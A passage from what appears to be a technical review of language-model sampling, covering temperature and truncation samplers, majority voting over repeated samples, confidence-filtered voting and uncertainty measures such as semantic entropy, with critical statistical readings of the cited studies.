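Nguyen and colleagues introduced the min-p sampler in *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) and reported higher accuracy on GSM8K. According to La Rosa, that evidence came from one model, Mistral-7B, at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, well above the usual defaults of 0.6 to 1.0. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed the gains in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They tried the same number of settings for every sampler and could not distinguish min-p's gains from those of the other samplers.

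The number of settings matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings of a sampler are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will overstate the true accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. A competing method tested at only one setting doesn't have its score inflated this way, so it will appear worse even if it is just as good.

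La Rosa's results suggest how to reconcile the two sides. On six models that kept their accuracy, none of the four truncation methods improved significantly on plain sampling at temperatures 0.7 or 1.0, after La Rosa corrected for the number of comparisons. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. However, each test had only 50 questions, too few to rule out a true gain of up to 9 points.

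La Rosa also tried truncation on four of the fragile models at temperature 1.3, and every method helped. The best method for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the best method recovered at least 32 of the 38 points lost. Min-p can therefore beat plain sampling by a wide margin at high temperatures without being better than other ways of cutting off improbable tokens. Lowering the temperature recovers most of the same loss, so truncation here repairs damage that the sampling itself caused. These results provide no evidence that truncation corrects errors the model makes at ordinary settings.

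### A benefit that rests on one answer

Salah and Muneer's experiment shows that chance differences in results can easily look like a benefit of random sampling. They gave 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems to xAI's Grok-4.1 at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At each temperature they used two prompts, each with reasoning on and off, and collected one answer per combination, for a total of 156 answers per temperature.

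| Temperature | Right answers out of 156 | With reasoning, out of 78 | Without reasoning, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 42 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 3 |

They note that the moderate temperatures outperformed temperature 0 and suggest that some random exploration may help even in structured mathematics. But the difference is one answer, which is not statistically significant. McNemar's statistic is at most 1 when the numbers of correct answers differ by one, and significance requires more than 3.84. An 80% chance of detecting a true improvement this small would require roughly 80,000 independent answers at each temperature. The drop from 50 to 46 at temperature 1 is not significant either. Even if four answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

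Salah and Muneer also report that the benefit of reasoning grew from 6 times at temperature 0 to 14.3 times at temperature 1. Reasoning produced 42 right answers at temperature 0 and 43 at temperature 1, compared with 7 and 3 without it. Almost all of the growth therefore comes from the four answers lost without reasoning. That loss could be chance, because if the two temperatures were equally good, ten right answers would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. If reasoning had been compared with five right answers at temperature 1 instead of three, the ratio would have been 8.6.

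The advice to combine a plain prompt with a temperature of 0.4 to 0.7 is no better supported. With reasoning on, that combination solved 23 of the 39 problems, compared with 21 at temperature 0. A step-by-step prompt at temperature 1 also solved 23. Temperature may still affect Grok-4.1, since 39 problems are too few to reveal a modest effect in either direction.

### Randomness as a way out of repetition

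Too little randomness can also make a model repeat itself. Once a model has written the same passage twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and greedy decoding has no random draws that could break the pattern. The model may then repeat the passage until it reaches the length limit. Salah and Muneer note that the documentation for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 partly to prevent endless repetition.

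*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) measured looping in models heavily compressed to save memory and time. Each weight, a number the model learned in training, took up about 2 bits instead of the usual 16. The models were tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 20 tokens appeared at least four times within 1,024 tokens.

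| Compressed model | Temperature | Right | Looping | Reached length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |

For the larger model, the fall in looping is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The rise in accuracy is less certain because it is only 22 problems in a single run, though a rise would be expected if more responses finish. The smaller model did not work at either temperature. Without compression, the two models score 93.0% and 92.4%, so randomness recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to compression.

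Alimaskina and colleagues got better results by detecting the loop than by trying to escape it. In many cases the model had already written an answer and then failed to stop. Their detector returns the earlier answer if there is one and otherwise reruns the problem on the uncompressed model. This raised the larger model's score from 65.0% to 73.2% and the smaller model's from 17.2% to 74.2%. Part of that gain comes from rerunning problems on a better model, so it does not measure the compressed model's ability to recover by itself.

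### Different temperatures solve different problems

Temperature matters more when someone draws many samples and needs only one of them to be right. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If c of N samples are right, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the N are all wrong. With 2 right answers among 10 samples, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@3 is 0.53.

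Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. They used four small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, as in earlier work, but the models solved some hard problems only at certain temperatures. When a problem counted as solved if any sample at any temperature was right, the share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6.

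That comparison gives the mixed temperatures twelve times as many samples. A fairer comparison used Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Increasing the samples at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, while spreading a similar number over all the temperatures solved two more. These counts exclude correct answers that GPT-5 judged to be lucky guesses. This check is necessary because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 13,312 random guesses would match any given answer about 13 times.

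One of the problems asks how many times a certain function equals zero. At temperature 0.7 the model solved it with a valid argument in 2 of 1,024 samples, and at 0.9 it never did. This alone is weak evidence that 0.7 suits the problem better, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 samples would contain no success about 13% of the time.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) provide firmer evidence in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three sets of questions. For nearly every question, the success rate followed one of two patterns. Either greedy decoding was right and the rate fell as the temperature rose, or greedy decoding was wrong and the rate rose to a single peak before falling. Many questions of the second kind were easy, and their success rate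 peaked at a temperature just above 0, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer. These errors were random, but greedy decoding had made them look systematic. For other questions of the second kind, the success rate peaked at a higher temperature and was very low even there.

Orly and colleagues also found that one well-chosen temperature recovers much of the benefit of mixing several. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, each with a 1% success rate, and each question gets 200 samples. Drawing 100 samples at each of the two temperatures solves each question with probability 63%, ignoring the small chance of success at the other question's temperature. If a compromise temperature has a 0.6% success rate on both questions, using it for all 200 samples raises that probability to 70%. If the compromise rate is 0.3%, the probability is only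 45%. Mixing is therefore better when the compromise rate is less than about half the best rate, but they found that the compromise rate is usually higher than that for questions of similar difficulty. The best single temperature depends on the number of samples, because drawing more samples makes harder questions feasible to solve.

Both experiments counted successes with an automatic check, such as comparing samples with the known answer or running a set of programming tests. A deployed system has to find the right sample some other way. If 2 of 1,024 answers are right, a majority vote will almost certainly return a wrong one. Wu and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty about its own tokens did not reliably identify the right answers to hard questions. For computer code with good tests, or a proof that a program can verify, pass@k is close to what a user would get. For an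 ordinary factual question, it shows only that the right answer is among the samples.

Another of their results suggests that some errors persist across temperatures. To save computation, they stopped sampling a question once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agreed and the most common answer was the same at every temperature. They also dropped the lowest temperatures. On Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe, this cut the share of questions Qwen3-1.7B solved from 55% to 42%, most likely because the model often settled on the same wrong answer at every temperature and sampling stopped before it produced a right one.

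### Why temperature 0 still varies

Outputs still vary slightly under greedy decoding because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

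A language model computes each token's score by adding up many products. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the chip divides up and orders the additions. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

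Different software has a similar effect. La Rosa cites a 2026 study by Masoudian and colleagues, who ran three models through five serving programs and found that test scores changed even under greedy decoding. La Rosa therefore used one program for the main comparisons and repeated part of the experiment in a second, where the collapse at temperature 1.3 appeared again. A single run at temperature 0 is thus one observation with some noise, which is another reason not to treat the difference between 49 and 50 right answers as meaningful.

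### Companies withdraw the controls

Users of the leading commercial models can no longer run most of these experiments. On 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google announced in its release notes that temperature, top-p and top-k were deprecated (Google, 2026). In its migration guide, Google tells developers to remove these settings from their requests, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the model ignores any custom value. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that, according to Google's guide, future models will return an error for requests that include these settings.

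Anthropic had already made a similar change. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets any of the three settings to a value other than the default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an unofficial guide for developers. OpenRouter (2026), which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores these settings for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning is switched off.

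Google's stated reason is that it has optimised the reasoning of its Gemini 3 models for the default settings. This is plausible because developers train reasoning models on the models' own sampled responses, and both DeepSeek's advice and the gpt-oss:20b result suggest that a low temperature can hurt such models. But the published sweeps include few reasoning models, most of them small, so outsiders cannot tell how much a different temperature would harm Gemini's performance. Some users were unhappy with the change. In *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum about the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash, one user argued that long conversations need lower values.

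Users can still change the prompt and, on many models, the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, removed the sampling settings but added an effort level. The unofficial guide recommends controlling the style of the output through the prompt. Anyone who needs a particular temperature can run an open model, which still has all the settings.

Repeating a question is a weaker test for systematic error when the user cannot control the sampling temperature. If the answers all agree, the user cannot check whether the model would answer differently at a higher temperature.

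## Experiments that take a majority vote over repeated samples

Experiments with majority voting since 2022 have found large gains on some tests and losses on others. The result depends mostly on how often the model's most common answer is right.

### The original result

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Their prompt contained a few worked examples, eight for arithmetic, so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 responses per question, took only the number after "The answer is" from each, and returned the most frequent number. They expected sound reasoning to reach the same answer even by different routes and faulty reasoning to reach different answers, which amounts to assuming that most errors are random.

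On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting, a gain of 17.9 points. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models gained the same amount, rising from 60.1% to 78.0%. The weakest model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, since a vote cannot help much when the right answer is rarely the most common. Gains were also smaller on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where wrong answers are more likely to coincide because there are few options. On one such test, PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7%.

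### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is much harder for small models. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from two small models without reasoning training. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

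| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypothesis using 47 of the questions and registered it before testing the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% and 65.6% of those 151 questions.

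Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, if the total gain on the rest is larger than the total loss. For example, suppose that on six of ten questions, a model is right 15% of the time and usually gives one particular wrong answer, while on the other four it is right 60% of the time. A single sample scores 33% on average. A vote over many samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right, so it scores 40%.

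Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a wrong answer can outvote the right one only if the right one has less than half the samples. With four options, the right answer can win with just over 25% of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses and gains in the table are close to these limits.

The headline percentages of questions on which voting lowered accuracy overstate the harm, because they count a fall from 3% to 0% the same as a fall from 47% to 0%. Voting lowers accuracy whenever the model's most common answer is wrong and the model is occasionally right. Since the vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, rates slightly below those figures were nearly inevitable. On a test where the vote is right 95% of the time, voting could hurt little more than 5% of the questions. The result therefore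 mostly reflects how hard GPQA Diamond is for these two models; Llama, at 27.3%, was barely better than random guessing. Still, voting can do harm on hard questions. On Bahuguna's 151 test questions, Qwen's average was 31.8% with or without voting.

### Three signals that failed to show when to vote

If a program could identify the questions on which voting makes answers less accurate, it could use a single sample for those. Bahuguna used the true answers to pick the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, and reached 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These figures are a few points too high because the same samples were used to pick the number and to score the results, but they still show that plain voting could be improved a lot. Bahuguna then looked for a signal that would work without the true answers.

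The first was agreement among eight samples. The program returned their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took the full 64-sample vote. This scored 36.8% and 31.2%, almost exactly the same as taking the full vote on every question. Bahuguna doesn't explain why the rule failed to improve the scores, but part of the reason is that when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will nearly always return the same answer. The rule therefore used fewer samples, about 40 to 46 per question instead of 64, but could hardly change the result.

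A better rule would have to recognise when the consensus is wrong, and agreement among samples is a poor guide to that. Where at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% on the other questions. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, about the same as on its other questions. Ding found a similar problem in a larger model, GPT-4.1. When at least 80% of its samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers agreed took 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

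The second signal was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over each whole response and took low entropy as a sign of confidence. But only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a response was the answer. Entropy at the answer token averaged 0.0536, and leaving that token out only changed the whole-response average from 0.2232 to 0.2237, so the signal measured how predictable the prose was.

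Bahuguna measured a third confidence signal, the answer margin, on a fresh set of 12,672 samples from Qwen. At the answer token, it compares the probability of the letter the model chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even samples that disagreed with the majority had median odds of at least 780 million to one in favour of their own letter. By that point the model has written several hundred words of reasoning that end in, say, option B, so the letter B is almost certain to follow whether or not the reasoning is sound.

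The margin was slightly informative across questions, exceeding odds of about 22,000 to one in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples of the same question. A high margin therefore suggests that a question is easy for the model, but doesn't detectably help in choosing between conflicting answers to it. Bahuguna tested only one model and did not build a voting rule from the margin, so it might still be useful in a more elaborate rule.

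### What a wrong consensus consists of

Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model is likely to give that answer on each independent draw, or because something else makes the samples depend on one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They used some batches of samples to estimate how likely a model was to give each answer to a question, simulated independent votes with those probabilities, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in a batch they had left out.

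For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the mathematics competition. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from Ding's study, in which participants wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have differed between participants. Allowing for such differences, Zhang and colleagues could account for all the remaining agreement. They cannot rule out a real difference between the two groups of models, because only the open models were all sampled using one fixed procedure.

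We would expect the open-model result if samples are independent given the question. In that case, a wrong consensus is only the answer the model is most likely to give, repeated across samples.

Models sometimes favor an answer partly because of its position in the list of options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling, while the larger GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. The content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 35% of the questions. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

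The drop in accuracy is uncertain because there were so few questions. The models' avoidance of D doesn't explain it well either, since Ding had picked questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The models' training data may have included some of the questions in their published order, but Ding did not test this. When every sample lists the options in the same order, the same position preference affects every vote. Reordering the options for each sample would make that part of the error vary, so voting could reduce it.

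### The same model with reasoning on and off

Bahuguna wanted to know whether reasoning models have the same problem but could not get usable results from the commercial services within a small budget. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran open models instead. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so any difference between the two modes comes from the reasoning. These two and four other models produced 74,944 samples, eight per question on five tests, at temperature 0.6.

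Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If n of the samples for a question are wrong, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = sum over a of n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of eight answers about the bridge are wrong, with 1913 appearing four times and 1915 and 1921 once each. The index is then (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six were the same.

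The table also gives the share of questions that each model mostly got wrong, meaning three or fewer of the eight samples were right. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Test | Model | Collision index, reasoning off | On | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
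| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The collision index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If a rise and a fall were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand tries. These comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve two related models and the same questions. The models also make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the questions they still get wrong may be of a different kind. To check whether this explained the rise, Althoubi kept only the questions that produced at least two wrong answers both with and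 without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, but the index can also rise if reasoning only removes random errors. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives two right answers, three copies of one wrong answer and three other wrong answers that all differ. The index is 6/30, or 0.2. If reasoning corrects only the last three answers, the index rises to 1, even though the systematic error is as common as before. Althoubi's figures don't show which of the two happened, but in both cases the remaining errors are more systematic and harder for a vote to fix.

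The right half of the table shows why voting is still useful. If most samples are right, the vote is right no matter how the wrong answers are distributed, so their distribution can matter only on questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Reasoning reduced the average share of these questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. They include some for which voting could not produce the right answer because every sample was wrong.

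On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed a quarter of the errors, both for the four reasoning models in the study and for the four without reasoning. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models, by 1.1 points compared with 3.5, because they made fewer errors to begin with. When at least one sample was right but most were wrong, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

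Althoubi also offers the concentration of errors as the missing explanation for why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe much the same distinction with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

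Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance is how far individual answers spread around that average. For a question with fixed options, the average answer is a list of probabilities, one for each option.

The bridge example shows how this relates to random and systematic error. Each answer can be written as a list with a 1 for the chosen year and a 0 for every other year, and its error is the squared distance from the right list. Models A and B are both wrong 60% of the time, so both have an average error of 1.2. If model A spreads its errors evenly over fifteen years, its variance is 0.82, or 68% of the error. Model B's variance is 0.48, or 40%. The variance share is higher for the model with random errors, as expected, but model A's error still includes some bias, and model B's includes some variance.

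To test the effect of repetition, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as must happen when samples are averaged. A majority vote can still correct errors, as it does for model A, because it returns only the most common answer.

Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Even on the same question, responses longer than the median were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Differences in what the studies measured may explain why Althoubi found wrong answers more alike with reasoning on. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short and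 also counted switches between right and wrong. A model that reasons may settle on one answer most of the time, yet give longer and less consistent responses when it doesn't. Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next, which itself adds some variation.

### Weighting votes by confidence

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared a plain vote, which counts every response equally, with one that weighted each response by the probability the model had given its text, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with the weights and 74.4% without them. The model gave almost the same probability to each of its responses, so the weights hardly differed.

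Althoubi tested weighted voting on a larger scale, with seven weighting methods, eight model settings and five tests, or 280 combinations. None was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons, because weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

However, with so few disagreements, the significance tests had little chance of detecting a difference. The 1.5% disagreement rate on GPQA amounts to three of its 198 questions, and three disagreements can't be statistically significant even if they all favor the same method. The average gain was 0.15 points on MATH-500, the largest test, and 0.6 points on AIME. There may well be a small benefit, but there isn't a large one, at least with eight samples.

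This appears to conflict with a result from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025). *Deep Think with Confidence* reports 99.9% on AIME 2025 with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote and 91.8% for a single response. They drew 512 responses per problem and scored each by how sharply the model's probabilities favoured a few tokens, for instance over the last 2,048 tokens. Their results for weighting alone agree with Althoubi's, since weighting every response by its average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across 14 pairings of model and test.

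The gains came from filtering. Fu and colleagues discarded the least confident 90% of the responses and held a weighted vote among the remaining 51 or so. Filtering can overturn a large majority for a wrong answer, which mild weighting can't. If 300 of 512 responses share a wrong answer and 200 are right, the right answer can still win among the 51 most confident responses, provided right responses tend to be more confident. This would correct a systematic error without any outside information. Althoubi did not test filtering, and the top 10% of eight samples would be less than one response.

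How well it works depends heavily on the model. These are the results for the version that uses the last 2,048 tokens and keeps the top 10%. HMMT and BRUMO are also mathematics competitions.

| Test | DeepSeek-8B, plain vote | Filtered | Qwen3-32B, plain vote | Filtered | GPT-OSS-120B, plain vote | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
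| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 89.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 | – | – |

DeepSeek-8B gained 5.5 points on average, while the other two models gained about half a point each. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem. GPT-OSS-120B lost slightly more than one problem on HMMT, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in wrong answers. Their repeated trials all used the same problems, so the averages are precise for these problems but are weak evidence of how the method would do on new ones. DeepSeek-8B gained 14 points on HMMT, or about four problems out of 30, which is the best evidence that filtering can sometimes overturn a wrong majority.

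A version of the method that abandons a response as soon as its confidence drops scored 97.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B while using 84.7% fewer tokens.

### Making the voters differ

A model may repeat an error because every sample starts from the same prompt, so varying the prompt might help. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition for AI systems with 50 olympiad-level problems. GPT-OSS-120B made eight attempts at each problem and could run code. With one standard prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then gave some of the attempts other instructions, such as to try small cases first or to work backwards from the conditions.

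| Attempts with the standard prompt | Attempts with other prompts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes the results worse, but the table doesn't support that, because each mixture was run only once and the standard set-up's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. The results do make a large benefit from diversity unlikely. For comparison, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts, a far bigger difference than any of the prompts made. The alternative prompts were probably also a little worse on their own. Three of them scored 37, 39 and 36 when all eight attempts used the same prompt.

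According to the competition's hosts, at least one of 20 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, six more than a majority vote solved on average. Some of that gap arose because the votes used only eight attempts. In the other cases, a wrong answer was more common than the right one, and a program that could check answers would have found some of those right answers.

Using different models is a stronger way to vary the votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models from a dozen developers on 305 multiple-choice questions, at temperature 0 and without internet access. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

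Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. But the fifteen models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat eleven of them, so it would be a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. It scored below the top four partly because it gave equal weight to the weakest models, which scored around 58%.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. That doesn't follow, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. The 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors, and Ding found the same tendency on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. Models from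 different companies are trained on much of the same text and tested on the same plausible wrong options, so a panel of them provides fewer independent votes than it has models.

### Voting on parts of an answer

Voting does much better when errors differ from sample to sample. Language models that correct grammar tend to change too much, rewriting sentences that were already correct. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) voted on each edit separately. They sampled eight corrected versions of a sentence from one model at temperature 1 and applied only the edits that appeared in enough of the eight. They chose the threshold for each test on separate practice data.

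A missing article or a wrong verb ending can usually be fixed in only one or two ways, so real corrections recur from sample to sample. Unnecessary changes vary because there are many ways to make a sentence sound nicer. If an edit gets too few votes, the original text stays, which is a safe default when most of the text was correct.

On CWEB-G, a set of web texts with few errors, Llama-3.1-8B did best when only edits that appeared in all eight samples were kept. Precision, the share of its edits that matched the human corrections, rose from 19.8% to 37.9%. Recall, the share of human corrections that it found, fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. F0.5, the usual score for this task, gives more weight to precision and rose from 22.9 to 36.9. A score with equal weights would also have risen, from about 30 to 35. On BEA-2019, another English test, Qwen3-8B's F0.5 rose from 56.3 to 68.7.

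The method helped less where there was less random over-correction to remove. On JFLEG, a test that rewards fluent rewriting, the same score fell for two of the three models. The method did not improve a model that other researchers had already trained to avoid unnecessary edits.

Even when Goto and colleagues required all eight samples to agree, 62% of Llama's remaining edits on CWEB-G did not match the human corrections. Some of these were probably acceptable alternatives that the annotators had not listed. The others are changes that the model makes every time it corrects the sentence, so no vote threshold can remove them without also removing the good edits.

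## Studies of whether a model's uncertainty reveals its errors

A system can use repeated samples not only for voting but also to measure how much a model's answers vary. It could then use that variation, or another measure of uncertainty, to choose which answers to check. This works only if wrong answers show more uncertainty than right ones, which is usually true of random errors but often not of systematic ones.

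### Ways to measure uncertainty

The cheapest measure is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, usually averaged so that long answers don't look uncertain merely for being long. A related measure is entropy, the spread of probability over the possible outcomes:

H = − sum over i of p_i ln(p_i)

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and highest when every outcome is equally likely.

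Both measures combine uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about its wording. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" with no uncertainty about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by computing entropy over meanings. They sampled ten answers at temperature 1, used another model to judge whether each pair of answers implied each other, and grouped those that did. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the samples.

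Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03

If all ten answers give the same wrong year, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical right answers.

In the bridge example, model A, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over fifteen different years, has a semantic entropy of about 2.30. Model B, which always answers 1931 or 1913, has a semantic entropy of 0.67. Model B is therefore much more certain by this measure, but voting gives the right year for model A and the wrong year for model B.

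Other measures don't need repeated samples. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. A user can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which is known as stated or verbalized confidence. This works even when the company hides the token probabilities. Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can train a small classifier called a probe to predict from them whether an answer is right.

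### Calibration and ranking

Calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones are separate strengths of a confidence score. To measure calibration, researchers often compute the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its band.

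AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

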